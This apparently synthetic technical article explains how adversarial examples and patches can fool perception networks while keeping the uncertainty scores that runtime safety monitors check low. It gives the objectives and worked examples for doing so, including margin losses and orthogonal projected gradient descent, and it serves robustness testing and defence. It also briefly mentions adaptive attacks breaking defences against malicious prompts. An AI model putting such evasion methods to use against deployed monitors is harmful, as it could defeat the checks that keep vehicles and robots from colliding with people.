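# Attacks that fool perception networks and their uncertainty estimates together

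## How perception networks report uncertainty and how monitors use it

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of which objects are present and where they are. Automated vehicles and mobile robots use this description to plan their movements, so an error in it can cause a collision. Because every network sometimes makes mistakes, engineers often also compute a score for how uncertain the output is. An uncertainty monitor checks this score at runtime, and the machine acts on the output only while the score stays below a threshold. When the score passes the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the machine slows down, stops or hands over control.

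Engineers designed these monitors mainly for ordinary errors, such as those caused by bad weather or unfamiliar objects. But an attacker who can alter the image, or place a printed pattern in front of the camera, may be able to make the network wrong while keeping its uncertainty score low, so the monitor doesn't flag the error. How hard this is depends on what the score measures.

### Scores from a single pass

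The simplest perception network is a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image. Its last layer computes a raw number z(c) for every class c, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Softmax confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its top class. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), depends on the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely.

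Both scores need no extra computation, but they share a weakness. Gal and Ghahramani argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence, although a model can be uncertain and still produce a high value. In their example, a single fitted function gives a large raw output at a point far from all the training data, and softmax converts it to a probability of 1. That probability does not show that other functions consistent with the training data would have given quite different outputs at the same point.

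### Scores from disagreement

Statisticians separate two sources of uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty lies in the input. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and more training would not settle which. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from having too little training data near the input to determine the network's weights well. Estimating model uncertainty requires several plausible models and a way to compare their answers.

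Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at run time, pass the same input through the network many times and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

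A deep ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default, each trained on the full training set. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. In one of the paper's experiments, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Adding networks raised the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction much faster than adding passes raised the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout's prediction, and dropout still gave confident answers for some letters.

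Three formulas turn a set of predictions into an uncertainty score. Let pₜ(c) be the probability that pass t, or ensemble member t, assigns to class c, and let P(c) be the average of pₜ(c) over all T passes or members.

- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, H(P) = −Σ P(c) log P(c). It captures data and model uncertainty together.
- Variance across passes is V(c) = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − P(c))². It captures disagreement about class c; a monitor usually averages it over the classes.
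- Mutual information is I = H(P) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. It is meant to isolate model uncertainty, since the subtraction removes whatever doubt each model already has by itself.

Smith and Gal (2018) showed in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. This explains why the variance, a cruder score, often behaves like the more principled mutual information.

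To illustrate the difference, suppose a camera faces a real stop sign, and three ensemble members each give a probability that the image shows one. For simplicity, the only alternative is "no stop sign". With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum entropy is 0.693.

| Probabilities from the three members | Average | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
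| 0.95, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.124 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00007 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the members disagree and all three scores are high, so any sensible threshold would trigger an alarm. The second row shows an ambiguous image. Every member gives the same uncertain prediction, so entropy is high while variance and mutual information are zero. In the last row, the ensemble misses a sign that is present, yet every score is low, and the variance is more than a thousand times smaller than in the first row. A monitor that uses any of these scores would therefore let the vehicle drive on.

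### What an object detector adds

Driving and robotics systems mostly rely on object detectors, which have to find an unknown number of objects in an image. A typical detector examines thousands of candidate locations. For each location, it predicts a box (position, width and height), an objectness score for whether any object is there, and class scores for what the object would be. Some detectors include objectness in the class scores instead of predicting it separately.

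Most candidates cover empty road or sky, and several cover the same pedestrian. The detector therefore first discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the best-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set fraction, and repeats with the next best remaining box. The planning software receives the final list, often a handful of boxes. Uncertainty scores are usually attached to the boxes on this list, so a missed object has no score of its own.

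### The monitor and its fallback

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described the basic use of such scores, which is to trust the prediction when confidence is above a chosen threshold and otherwise turn to a human or a simpler model. Vehicle designs use more elaborate versions of the same pattern. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor raises a safety flag when it detects a scene unlike the training data, and the vehicle then switches from its learned perception to a deterministic path without AI. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a supervising layer for driving software, cites a controller called SODA-MPC that monitors ensemble uncertainty and switches to a mode based on reachability analysis, which computes the states a system could reach.

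A monitor needs more than a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, requires the designer to specify the assumption being monitored, the signal and how often it updates, the decision rule, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. The deadline matters as much as the score, because an alarm is of little use once a vehicle can no longer stop in time. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, calls for monitors to trigger while some safety margin is left, after allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

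Fallbacks also have drawbacks. In the simulated drives of *AutoAgent0*, some routes that would have ended in a collision ended in a standstill instead, because the software found no acceptable way to continue. A standstill is safer than a collision, but a vehicle that stops too often is useless and, on a fast road, dangerous. The false alarm rate, the share of unattacked inputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, therefore limits how strict the threshold can be. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% would mean one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers have good reason to loosen the threshold until false alarms are rare, but loosening it also makes it easier for an attack to stay below it.

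### Adversarial examples and patches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise rarely has this effect. In their experiments on handwritten digits, about half of the images were still classified correctly after noise had made them hard for a person to read, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

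The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define it as a set of allowed perturbations around the original image. The most common choice lets each pixel value change by at most ε. If ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 can take any value from 92 to 108.

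Finding the worst image within the budget is an optimisation problem. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y, and the gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats one small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π returns any pixel that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. The method is called projected gradient descent because increasing the loss is equivalent to descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that it reached very similar loss values, so they conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients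 would do little better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

In the formula, L can be any quantity that the network computes smoothly from the image, and it need not involve the label. Variance, entropy and mutual information all qualify, so an attacker can use the same procedure to lower an uncertainty score.

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, optimised to make a network err, that an attacker places in the scene. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera's data, as they would to change every pixel. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised the pattern over many images at once, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work against backgrounds the attacker had never seen. In their best-known test, the network labelled a photograph of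 a banana on a table "banana" with 97% softmax confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. A monitor that used softmax confidence would have scored the wrong label as slightly more reliable than the right one. *DPatch* (2018) applied the idea to object detectors.

### Why researchers expected attacks to look uncertain

Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, called the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that an adversarial change, which carries no real meaning, must push the image off the manifold. The network has seen no training data there that would make its possible versions agree, so they should disagree, and the resulting uncertainty should expose the attack.

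Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, used a one-step gradient attack in early tests of ordinary and dropout networks on handwritten digits. Both kinds of network made errors. The ordinary network made them confidently, but the entropy of the dropout networks' predictions rose as the perturbation grew. When a multi-step attack pushed digits towards "0", the dropout networks became confident only once the image had begun to look like a zero to a person. Li and Gal cautioned that some attacks keep the perturbation as small as possible and may produce images that stay close to the data.

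Feinman and colleagues, who used 50 dropout passes per image, got results that are more mixed than the theory. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of cases when an iterative attack stopped as soon as the label flipped. When the same attack continued well past that point, uncertainty rose in only 4.0% of cases. The attack did not target the uncertainty score, but the extra steps were enough to make the network confident in the wrong label. Feinman and colleagues also used a separate measure of distance from the training data, which did react to these images. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that a later attack built with knowledge of the dropout detector bypassed it.

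Smith and Gal point out that an attack that maximises the probability of a wrong class also lowers predictive entropy. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so a sufficiently confident error makes both low. In their tests on photographs of cats and dogs, an attacked image had higher predictive entropy than an unattacked one in only about 7% of random pairings, far worse than guessing. Mutual information was higher for the attacked image in about 73%. They also mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on digits and found "holes", regions where it gave confident answers for meaningless images. They argue that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one solution to the training problem. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of the holes.

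### Agreement under a shared weakness

An ensemble helps against attacks only if its members fail differently. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including networks trained on separate images. The error rates varied widely. Examples made for one simple linear classifier caused an error rate of 87.1% in a similar one, while the rates between two networks with hidden layers were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. But these perturbations were the smallest that worked on the source network, and an attacker who knows the ensemble can optimise against all its members together.

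This is easier when the members are similar. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a study of models that fit the same data about equally well, found evidence that attacks transfer better between more similar models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct perturbations of one image it takes to fool a given share of a pool of digit classifiers. Pools that mixed architectures and training methods required clearly more perturbations than pools whose members differed only in their starting weights. Deep ensembles are usually built in almost exactly the second way. The study counted any changed prediction as a success, so it does not establish that the fooled models give the same wrong answer.

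A targeted patch can make different networks agree on the same wrong class. Brown and colleagues optimised a single patch to make five image classifiers of different designs report a toaster. They did not measure disagreement between the classifiers, but when such a patch fools all of them with high confidence, the variance between their outputs is close to zero. Variance and mutual information measure whether models agree, and agreement is evidence that the models are right only to the extent that they would have erred in different ways. An attacker looks for inputs on which they make the same error.

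## Setting up a fair test of an uncertainty monitor

When an attack fails to fool a monitor, either the monitor is robust or the attack was poor. To tell the two apart, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask evaluators to write down a threat model before they run anything, stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without a threat model, no experiment could contradict a claim that the system is safe. A test of an uncertainty monitor also needs a fixed alarm threshold and a rule for counting successes.

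### The attacker's goal and knowledge

The attacker's goal determines which errors count. Some attackers want any wrong output (an untargeted attack), while others want a particular one (a targeted attack). On a road, many errors are harmless, since a vehicle that mistakes a lorry for a bus will still brake for it. An evaluator should therefore count only errors that could make the machine act dangerously, such as a missed stop sign. Published figures are hard to compare because, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, papers proposing attacks usually report targeted success, which is harder to achieve, while papers proposing defences report untargeted success.

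*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge of the monitor can mount only an unaware attack, optimised against the perception network alone. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of monitor is in place and how it was trained, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. This attacker builds a surrogate model and hopes that an attack on it will also fool the real monitor. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by training the attacker's model on one half of a training set and the defender's on the other. An attacker with full knowledge also has the weights and can compute the gradient of the uncertainty score directly.

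Evaluators should assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the perception network and its uncertainty monitor. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers treat the algorithm as public and keep only a key secret. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A secret alarm threshold would probably fail the second condition, because anyone who owns the same model of car can show it images and watch when it slows down. Randomness drawn afresh for every input meets both conditions. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume the attacker knows the weights, the defence and the distribution of the random draws, but not the draws themselves. Against Monte Carlo dropout, such an attacker knows how often units switch off, but not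 which ones will be off in the next pass.

Recent work on language models supports the same view. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke several defences against malicious prompts with adaptive attacks and concluded that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only on a fixed set of attacks. However, an attack described as "adaptive" may not be a strong test. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that retrieve documents, notes that researchers use the term too loosely and describes its own attacker as adaptive but minimal.

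### The allowed change to the scene

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the change to each pixel is a poor model of real threats, since few attackers can edit a camera's pixels. They still find the limit useful because a system that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though passing this test proves much less. For an adversarial patch, the evaluator has to state the patch's size and position, and the distances, angles and lighting conditions under which it must work.

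The evaluator should also check that the attack stayed within its limit on pixel changes. Software often rescales an image's pixel values before the network receives them, which can accidentally change a limit of 8 brightness levels. *GraphRectify* (2026), which tests detectors of adversarial images, converts its limits for each dataset to prevent this.

### The threshold and its false alarms

Designers should set the monitor's alarm threshold on unattacked recordings before anyone runs the attack. At ten frames a second, even a false alarm rate of 1% per frame produces about six false alarms a minute, which is more than passengers would tolerate.

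One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row, but false alarms come in clusters because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Low sun that raises the uncertainty in one frame will usually raise it in the next ten as well. If frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and a vehicle would stop needlessly about once in 28 hours. The true rate is much higher, and measuring it requires long recordings of ordinary driving.

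The rule also makes the attacker's task easier. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of attacked frames. If we again assume independence, it flags all three frames of a given run only about 22% of the time (0.6³). The chance of at least one such run rises to about 70% over a full second, but waiting that long may not leave enough time to brake. If an adaptive attack cuts the flagged share to 20%, that chance falls to about 5%. Here too the frames are related, and a patch that escapes the monitor in one frame will often escape it in the next. The evaluator should therefore run the complete alarm rule on whole approaches to an object and count each approach as one attempt.

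### Counting joint successes

The joint success rate is the share of attempts in which the output is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. The invented figures below show why neither of the two more common scores can replace it. An evaluator runs three attacks on 1,000 frames that the network interprets correctly without an attack. The monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% per frame.

| Attack | Output wrong | Alarm raised | Output wrong and no alarm |
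|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| Very faint | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Adaptive | 700 | 250 | 480 |

Only the joint success rate shows that the adaptive attack is the most dangerous. It is 48% for that attack, compared with 5% for the unaware attack and 6% for the very faint one. The unaware attack has the highest attack success rate, at 95%, but the monitor catches almost all of its errors. The very faint attack has the lowest detection rate, at 5% of frames, but the network still reads 900 of its frames correctly, so there is little to detect. Readers can't calculate the joint rate from the other two scores, because alarms and errors are not independent. For the adaptive attack, multiplying the 70% success rate by the 75% of frames without an alarm gives 52.5%, which is too high.

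A joint success rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would reduce joint success to zero. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) combine the two in one measure, SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed jointly when the false alarm rate is N%. They report it at 5%, a common choice in research on detectors, and at 50%, an extreme at which the detector would reject half of all good inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommend 1%, preferably with a curve covering every threshold. For a camera at ten frames a second, a 5% rate would mean 30 false alarms a minute. A vehicle needs a threshold that raises fewer false alarms, which can only help the attacker, so joint success rates published at 5% are more likely to understate the danger than to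 exaggerate it.

### Serving two aims at once

An adaptive attack has to find an image that fools the network and also keeps the score low. The usual method combines the two aims in one objective and minimises

A(x) + λ · U(x)

where A is small when the network gives the attacker's chosen wrong output, U is the uncertainty score, and λ sets how much the score matters. With λ too small, the attack fools the network and triggers the alarm. With λ too large, it pushes the score far below the threshold, which gains nothing, while the network still gives the right answer. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The right λ is unknown in advance, and a value that suits the start of the search may not suit its end.

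Their first remedy does without λ. At each step, the attack works on A if the network does not yet give the wrong output, and on U if it does. This leaves another problem, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions and each step then undoes the one before. Their second remedy removes from each step the part that would disturb the other aim. If a is the direction that best serves fooling the network and u the direction that best lowers the score, a step towards fooling becomes

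d = a − (a·u / u·u) u

For an image of two pixels, let a = (3, 1) and u = (−3, 1). To a first approximation, a step along a improves the fooling aim by 10 units and worsens the evasion aim by 8. The formula gives d = (0.6, 1.8), and a step along d improves the fooling aim by 3.6 and leaves the evasion aim unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both remedies on three published detectors, and only the second on a fourth because that detector was slow. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. The table gives the success rate from each detector's original evaluation, then the better result from the new attacks.

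| What the detector examines | Original evaluation | New attack, 5% false alarms | New attack, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of "honeypot" patterns planted in training | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Activity in the network's inner layers | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Disagreement with a second network that receives a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

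With a budget about three times larger, every attack reached 100% at 5% false alarms. Neither remedy was always better. Against the detector of inner activity, the first reached 83% and the second 37%, so an evaluator should try both. None of the four detectors is strictly an uncertainty monitor, although the third comes close. They are relevant because each compares a score with a threshold, as an uncertainty monitor does, and each had looked strong until someone attacked it with a better method. The result for the pixel statistics is less direct because the attackers had to rebuild the detector with a different final stage.

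### How a test can miss a weakness

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The designers had run adaptive evaluations of nearly all of them, yet all thirteen failed against better attacks built from known tools. Most of the results are accuracies, the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly, but the same evaluation mistakes can equally undermine tests of monitors.

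Some attack objectives were badly scaled. One detector rejected an image if random noise changed the prediction too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example took too many steps. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four terms, but only the first, which aimed to fool the classifier, had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term would outweigh the other three. The designers' version of projected gradient descent also left out the sign function, which makes every step the same size. Without it, the step shrinks with the gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller for a confident network than for an undecided one. Instead of optimizing a sum, Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified image and blended it with the original until the mixture passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, with no attacks detected.

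A test can also use an attack with the wrong objective. The detector *The Odds are Odd* compares the network's raw outputs with and without added noise, and had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. It caught standard attacks because the network was either abnormally confident about their images or abnormally close to changing its label. Tramèr and colleagues instead made attack images whose raw outputs matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none once they also averaged over the noise. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently broke the same defence. Even a detector trained on their adaptive attack caught only 2.9% of new attempts at a false alarm rate of 5%. This suggests that adding an alarm for suspiciously low uncertainty to an uncertainty monitor would help little, since an attacker can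 aim for an ordinary value.

Randomness in a defence can hide the gradient an attack needs, so a fair test should average the gradient over many random draws. ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 35% accuracy against an attack that used one draw per step, but only 15% when the attack averaged the gradient over 40 draws. Monte Carlo dropout is also random, so tests of it need the same averaging. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a dropout-based detector failed, and they needed one averaged over dropout draws to break it.

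Running an attack for too few steps has the same effect. One defence trained an ensemble to disagree about the less likely classes, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and increasing it to 250 cut accuracy to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times lowered it to 0%.

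Finally, a surrogate may be too unlike the real system. The original evaluation of k-Winners Take All, a defense that deliberately destroys useful gradients, relied partly on attacks transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues warn that networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. They attacked the defended network itself, averaging gradients over 20,000 nearby points, and reduced the accuracy of the stronger version of the defense from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

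### Telling a robust monitor from a weak attack

Several inexpensive checks, most of them from the list by Carlini and colleagues, can expose a failed attack.

- **Remove the monitor.** The attack should still beat the undefended network. If it can't, its failure against the monitored system means nothing.
- **Raise the budget.** Joint success should rise with it and eventually reach 100%, because an attacker without limits could replace the whole image with an ordinary photograph of something else. One ensemble in the study by Tramèr and colleagues kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget large enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, a sure sign that the attack had failed.
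- **Double the steps.** The result should barely change.
- **Compare with cruder attacks.** An adaptive attack should clearly beat an unaware one, random noise and methods that use no gradients, on individual images as well as on average.
- **Fix the randomness.** An attack on a randomised monitor should succeed when the random draws are held constant.

These checks can also support a claim of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one system, a set of detectors trained on adversarial examples, from 55% to 37% at a 5% false alarm rate. They believed the 37% figure because the design was simple, and because running the attack with twice as many steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

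A stricter check is to plant a weakness and test whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep the network's inner layers and retrain its last layer so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the perturbation budget. An attack fails the test if it finds adversarial examples for fewer than 95% of the images. For a detector, they plant examples that it does not flag, then repeat the test with the detector's decision reversed, because an attack that ignores the detector could pass the first version by luck. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attacks failed the test. The designers of one detector had reported 99% robust accuracy using an attack that ignored the detector. An attack aimed at both the network and the detector passed the test and reduced that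 accuracy to below 12%. Passing the test does not prove that an evaluation is sound. One attack passed even though its users had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes.

Current practice follows this advice unevenly. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting attack success alongside detection, so that a weak attack doesn't make the detector look better than it is. *GraphRectify* uses four attacks that target the classifier and detector together, but all four follow gradients and the longest runs for 100 steps, fewer than the 250 that the ensemble above required. Tramèr and colleagues held that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that view by giving AI agents a defence's paper and code, a perturbation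 limit and 1,000 images to attack. As these agents improve, the work needed to tailor an attack will protect a monitor less.

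## Attacks on classifiers that lower softmax, dropout and ensemble uncertainty

An unaware attack changes the uncertainty score without being designed to, and published results differ on the direction. In some experiments the score rises, which would reveal the attack. In others it falls, so a monitor would rate the attacked image as more reliable than the original.

### What unaware attacks do to the score

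*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests three standard attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. The attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Across 16 image datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64% to about 4% or less under each attack. The entropy of its predictions also fell on most datasets, so an entropy monitor would tend to rate the attacked images as more reliable than the originals.

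*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that raised uncertainty instead of lowering it, in a network that sorts pictures of ordnance into four types. Lekhak and colleagues ran the network 100 times per image, with dropout in a single layer just before the output, and used the variance as the uncertainty score. An unattacked picture of a grenade had a variance of 0.222. Projected gradient descent made the network classify it as a landmine and raised the variance to 2.454, and a larger perturbation raised it to 5.614. One-step attacks also changed the label, but raised the variance only to between 0.278 and 0.555. An unattacked but noisy picture had a variance of 0.839, so a threshold loose enough to accept that picture would have missed every one-step attack. All the attack figures come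 from this one grenade, and Lekhak and colleagues warn that other attacks may not show the same trend.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scale of the score. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. Values above 2 suggest that Lekhak and colleagues measured the variance of the network's raw outputs instead. An attack that pushes an image far past the decision boundary can raise that variance while lowering the variance of the probabilities. For example, if the wrong class leads the right one by 8 units of raw output in one dropout pass and by 14 in another, the variance of that lead is 9. But softmax turns both leads into probabilities above 0.999, and the variance of those probabilities is about 0.00000003.

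Dropout variance also depends on when the attack stops, as Feinman and colleagues found on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On MNIST, the variance rose for 99.2% of the digits when the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, but for only 60.7% when it continued well past that point. The attacks on CLIP ran for 100 steps, which left many steps for raising the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

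*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects standard attacks at very high rates, but it needs a batch of images rather than a single one. It compares the batch with a reference set of unattacked images, testing whether the network's inner features are spread out differently or react differently to added noise. An unusually narrow spread counts as evidence of an attack, as does an unusually wide one, so the detector does not depend on attacked images looking uncertain. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent at a limit of 4 brightness levels.

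Of these four studies, only Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on the detection score. Lu and colleagues describe some of their attacks as adaptive, but those attacks are adapted to make CLIP misclassify and have no entropy term. Against Zhou and colleagues' adaptive attack, USAD still flagged 81.8% of ten-image batches and 99.8% of twenty-image batches. When the part of the test that measures spread was used alone, its detection rate on ten-image batches fell from 100% to 18.6%. The attack combined fooling the classifier and evading detection in a single objective, a method that has made other detectors look stronger than they were, so the true detection rates may be lower.

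A vehicle could not easily use such a test. At ten frames a second, collecting ten frames takes a full second, and they show nearly the same scene, whereas the guarantee on false alarms assumes that unattacked batches resemble the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the images can also trigger the test. The test is also weaker when a batch includes unattacked images. When 40 of 50 images were unattacked, USAD flagged only 35% of batches, even though the attack was not designed to evade detection.

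### Pushing softmax confidence past the boundary

Softmax confidence is the easiest score to manipulate because it depends only on the outputs that the attack is already changing. Once the network predicts the wrong class, the attacker can keep changing the input in the same direction until that class scores far above the others.

Carlini and Wagner use an attack that makes this margin explicit. It looks for an image x′ that minimises

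‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distortion. Distortion here means the Euclidean distance between the attacked image and the original, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The constant c sets how much fooling the network matters compared with keeping the change small, and the attack finds a good value by repeated trials. The second term is the margin loss:

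ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ z(i) − z(t), −κ )

Here z(t) is the raw output for the attacker's target class t, and the inner maximum is the largest raw output among the other classes. The loss is positive when another class has the highest output and negative when the target does. It stops falling once the target leads by κ, so the attack doesn't add distortion to raise confidence beyond that margin.

In the invented example below, a camera faces a stop sign, the attacker wants the network to classify the sign as a speed limit sign, and κ is 5.

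| Image | Raw output: stop sign | Raw output: speed limit | Raw output: give way | Margin loss | Top class and softmax confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Stop sign, 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Just past the boundary | 5 | 5.2 | 1 | −0.2 | Speed limit, 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Well past the boundary | 3 | 8 | 1 | −5 | Speed limit, 0.99 | 0.05 |

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes produces the values in the middle row, which any sensible monitor would flag. With κ set to 5, the attack continues until it reaches the values in the last row, where softmax confidence and entropy are exactly the same as for the original image. The attacker can also choose κ so that the confidence matches that of ordinary images, which defeats a monitor that flags extreme confidence.

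A stricter threshold makes the attack only a little harder. With two classes, a lead of κ gives the target a softmax confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−κ)). Passing a threshold of 0.9 takes a lead of 2.2, a threshold of 0.99 takes 4.6, and a threshold of 0.999 takes 6.9. With ten classes, the lead needed is at most 2.2 higher. The stricter threshold is a much bigger problem for the designer, because a threshold of 0.999 would raise a false alarm on the unattacked stop sign in the table.

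Carlini and Wagner apply the loss to the network's raw outputs because probabilities vary too widely for any single value of c to suit the whole search. Raw outputs usually vary by about one order of magnitude, while probabilities vary by several. The success of their later attack on dropout depended on this choice.

### The dropout detector and how it fell

The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues relies on unattacked images keeping their labels whichever units dropout turns off, and on attacked images sometimes losing their false labels.

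In Carlini and Wagner's version of the detector, the network runs L times with dropout on, and pₗ is the list of class probabilities from pass l. The uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖pₗ‖² − ‖(1/L) Σₗ pₗ‖²

U equals the variance across passes, summed over all classes, and is zero when every pass gives the same answer. Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes, after finding that the exact number made little difference above 20, and flagged an image when U exceeded 0.02. On MNIST, this setting caught 96% of the images from two older, simpler attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

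The threshold is strict. If 29 passes confidently predict one class and a single pass confidently predicts another, U is 0.064, three times the limit. An attacker therefore has to fool practically every pass, not just their average.

Carlini and Wagner first ran their own attack without trying to evade the detector, which caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. This fits the intuition behind the defence, since an attack that minimises the change to an image tends to leave it close to the decision boundary, where switching off a few units can change the label back.

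Their first adaptive attempt reused a method that had beaten other detectors. They treated "attacked" as one more class and gave it the raw output

(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ z(i)

where τ is the alarm threshold. When U is above τ, this value exceeds every ordinary raw output and the extra class wins. When U is below τ, an ordinary class wins. An image that this enlarged classifier assigns to the target class has therefore fooled the network and the detector together. On paper the attack was aimed correctly, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The reason was the scaling problem described above. U comes from probabilities, so its influence on the objective varied too much for any value of c to balance it, and gradient descent rarely found a solution.

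The successful attack drops U from the objective altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew K random sets of units to switch off, which gave them K fixed networks, and added up the margin losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′), for j = 1 to K

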